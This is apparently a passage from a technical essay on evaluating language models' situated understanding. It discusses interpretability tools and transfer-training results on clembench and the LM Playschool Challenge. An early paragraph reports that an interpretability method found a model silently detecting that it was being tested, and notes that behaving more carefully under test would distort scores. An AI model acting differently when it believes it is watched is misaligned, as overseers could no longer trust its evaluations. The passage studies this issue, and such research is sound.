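A newer method doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies earn a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate, which encourages descriptions that preserve the information in the activation.

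Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to look for problems and found cases in which the model detected that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. This matters for validity because a model could behave more carefully when it detects a test, and its score would then depend partly on that detection. Correlations between test scores wouldn't reveal the effect, since it could occur on every test.

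However, the training doesn't directly reward faithfulness, so a description could contain a false statement and still be good enough to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their cases with independent methods, and a tester who read "the user has accepted the offer" in such a description would need to do the same.

None of this fully explains how a model produces its answers. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand neural networks by taking them apart into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, though the team doesn't consider those tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already turned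 away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense. Cammarata blames that model's design and weak tools, and reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons in better-designed image models are easy to interpret.

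Even if this holds for language models, it helps with only part of the problem. A tester could know what every neuron responds to and still not know which combination of them, if any, counts as "conversational grounding". Freiesleben's complaint that interpretability covers mostly narrow behaviours therefore still applies to broad capabilities. It applies less well to a single step, such as keeping track of two candidate blocks. A tester can break a broad capability into steps like that.

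### Training as an intervention

Testers can also intervene without looking inside a model. If two tasks share a capability, and training on task A improves that capability, the model should get better at task B:

gain(A→B) = score on B after training on A − score on B before.

Unlike a correlation, this gain can differ between directions. Learning to drive a lorry probably helps with driving a car more than the reverse.

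*Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* applied this idea to clembench in August 2026. The study split two-player games by role, so giving clues and guessing words in Taboo are separate tasks. This produced 15 tasks from nine games. Nine of the tasks are verbal, such as those in Taboo, Codenames and versions of Wordle with extra help. The other six are visuospatial, such as describing a grid, drawing one from instructions or moving through a simulated house.

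The researchers made 15 copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and trained each on 585 transcripts of successful play at one task. Every copy then played all 15 tasks, with a larger Qwen model as its partner where the game needed one. The researchers compared the copies with the untrained model on quality scores because these exclude episodes that ended in a rule violation.

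They found that training on visuospatial games transferred best, even to verbal games, and that training on a task wasn't always the best way to improve at it. For instance, training the model to ask questions in a word-guessing game didn't raise its score at that, but training it to draw grids raised the same score by 47 points. Some transfer went only one way. Training a model to give drawing instructions improved its descriptions in the reference game by 20 points, but training it on those descriptions made its drawing instructions 13 points worse.

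Scores on two tasks improved whatever the training. One was answering "yes" or "no" in the word-guessing game, where all 15 copies gained between 77 and 90 points. Since scores can't exceed 100, the untrained model must have scored 10 or less. A model of this size can surely answer correctly whether a cat is an animal, so it seems likelier that any training on successful games fixed a fault in how it answered, such as adding an explanation. The other task was guessing in Codenames, where training on that task produced the smallest gain of the 15. Neither result is evidence that particular games share a capability.

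The published results allow a rough test of the prediction that verbal training helps most with other verbal tasks. With those two tasks left out, the table shows how often training on one task raised the score on another.

| Trained on | Verbal tasks improved | Visuospatial tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| A verbal task | 20 of 56 (36%) | 23 of 54 (43%) |
| A visuospatial task | 19 of 42 (45%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

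Verbal training helped verbal tasks no more often than it helped visuospatial tasks, so the prediction fails. The advantage of visuospatial training is also less certain than it looks, because each task had only about 20 test episodes. In a game scored as won or lost, one extra win adds about 5 points, so training with no real effect would still raise some scores by luck. The researchers' best selection of training tasks beat 1,000 random selections, but they chose it using the same scores, so it would have beaten random selections even if every difference had been noise.

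A lack of transfer is also hard to interpret. On four of the 15 tasks, including all three Wordle tasks, the model didn't improve after training on the task itself. If training on task A didn't improve the score on A, it probably didn't strengthen whatever A requires, so an unchanged score on task B isn't evidence that the two tasks have nothing in common.

The researchers also tested whether changes to the model's parameters could reveal shared capabilities without further play. On a scale from 0 to 1, the changes for two roles in the same game overlapped by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.24 for roles in different games. Yet practising either Taboo role lowered the score on the other by about 13 points, even though their changes overlapped by 0.36. Overlap seems to indicate which game a model practised rather than what it can do afterwards. The researchers describe the work as exploratory,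 and it would need more test episodes and other models before anyone used it to revise the network.

### Playpen and the LM Playschool entries

Larger training efforts have used Playpen, software that Horst and colleagues introduced in 2025 for training models on clembench games. The researchers found that imitating good transcripts made a model better at new rounds of the games but worse at some other skills, while learning from the results of its own play improved its skills more evenly.

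In the LM Playschool Challenge of 2026, teams trained Qwen models with Playpen. The organisers then tested the models on hidden episodes from both familiar kinds of game and families of games the teams hadn't seen. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* gives the official clemscores for all 11 entries, which the following table groups by the size of the original model.

| Original model | Familiar games: untrained, best entry | Unseen games: untrained, best entry | Entries that improved on unseen games |
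|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 13.4, 50.8 | 3.7, 15.6 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 billion | 34.0, 37.8 | 18.0, 16.6 | 0 of 3 |
| 9 billion | 41.1, 59.2 | 24.9, 23.4 | 0 of 3 |
| 27 billion | 64.3, 56.4 | 43.5, 30.0 | 0 of 1 |

If training on the games had produced a general capability for situated understanding, scores on unseen games should have risen too. Instead, they fell for all seven entries based on the larger models. The smallest model's scores rose from almost zero, but its best entry still scored below the untrained model with 4 billion parameters.

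### Capability or output format

A clemscore can rise because a model plays better or because it has learned to follow the required format, such as writing "CLUE:" in the right place. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* tracked both parts of the score during the training of one of the 2-billion-parameter entries.

| Stage | Episodes completed | Quality | clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.6% | 41.7 | 11.9 |
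| After imitating whole successful games | 85.6% | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| After training on single moves | 83.8% | 63.7 | 53.3 |
| After corrections guided by a larger model | 83.3% | 68.6 | 57.1 |

The final clemscore would have been about 34.7 if only the completion rate had changed, and 19.6 if only quality had. Most of the gain therefore came from finishing episodes without breaking the rules, and nearly all of that part came in the first stage. Quality then rose by 15 points while completion fell slightly, so the later gains can't have come from completing more episodes, though they could have come from better play at these particular games. This entry gained 6.5 points on unseen games, compared with 32.9 on familiar ones.

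In *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, the developer trained a model on all the games, then concentrated on Wordle, where the model kept repeating guesses that the game had already rejected. On familiar kinds of game, completion rose from 47% to 83% and quality from 28 to 50. On unseen games, completion fell from 35% to 33%, so the model hadn't learned to follow the rules of games in general. Its score on the instruction-following test IFEval also dropped, from 68.5 to 51.9. Quality on unseen games did rise, from 10.6 to 23.8, but 82.5% of that gain came from three unfamiliar variants of Wordle, so the improvement transferred mainly to closely related games.

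The low starting scores may be misleading too. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* cites research suggesting that this kind of training mostly strengthens mechanisms a model already has. A model that completes 29% of its episodes before training and 86% afterwards may have had much of the necessary ability all along, in which case its first score was too low and its improvement overstates what it learned.

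A better experiment would vary the format and the game separately. Testers could train one copy of a model on good transcripts of the blocks test, and another on transcripts with the same labels and rules but arbitrary moves. Both copies would then take the blocks test with its usual labels, the blocks test with new labels, the codes test, and an arithmetic test. If both copies improved equally, they learned the format. If only the first copy improved, and only with the usual labels, it learned to ground only in the setting it had practised. If the first copy also improved with the new labels and on the codes test, but not on the arithmetic test, the testers would have good evidence that a capability common to both grounding tests causes part of the scores.
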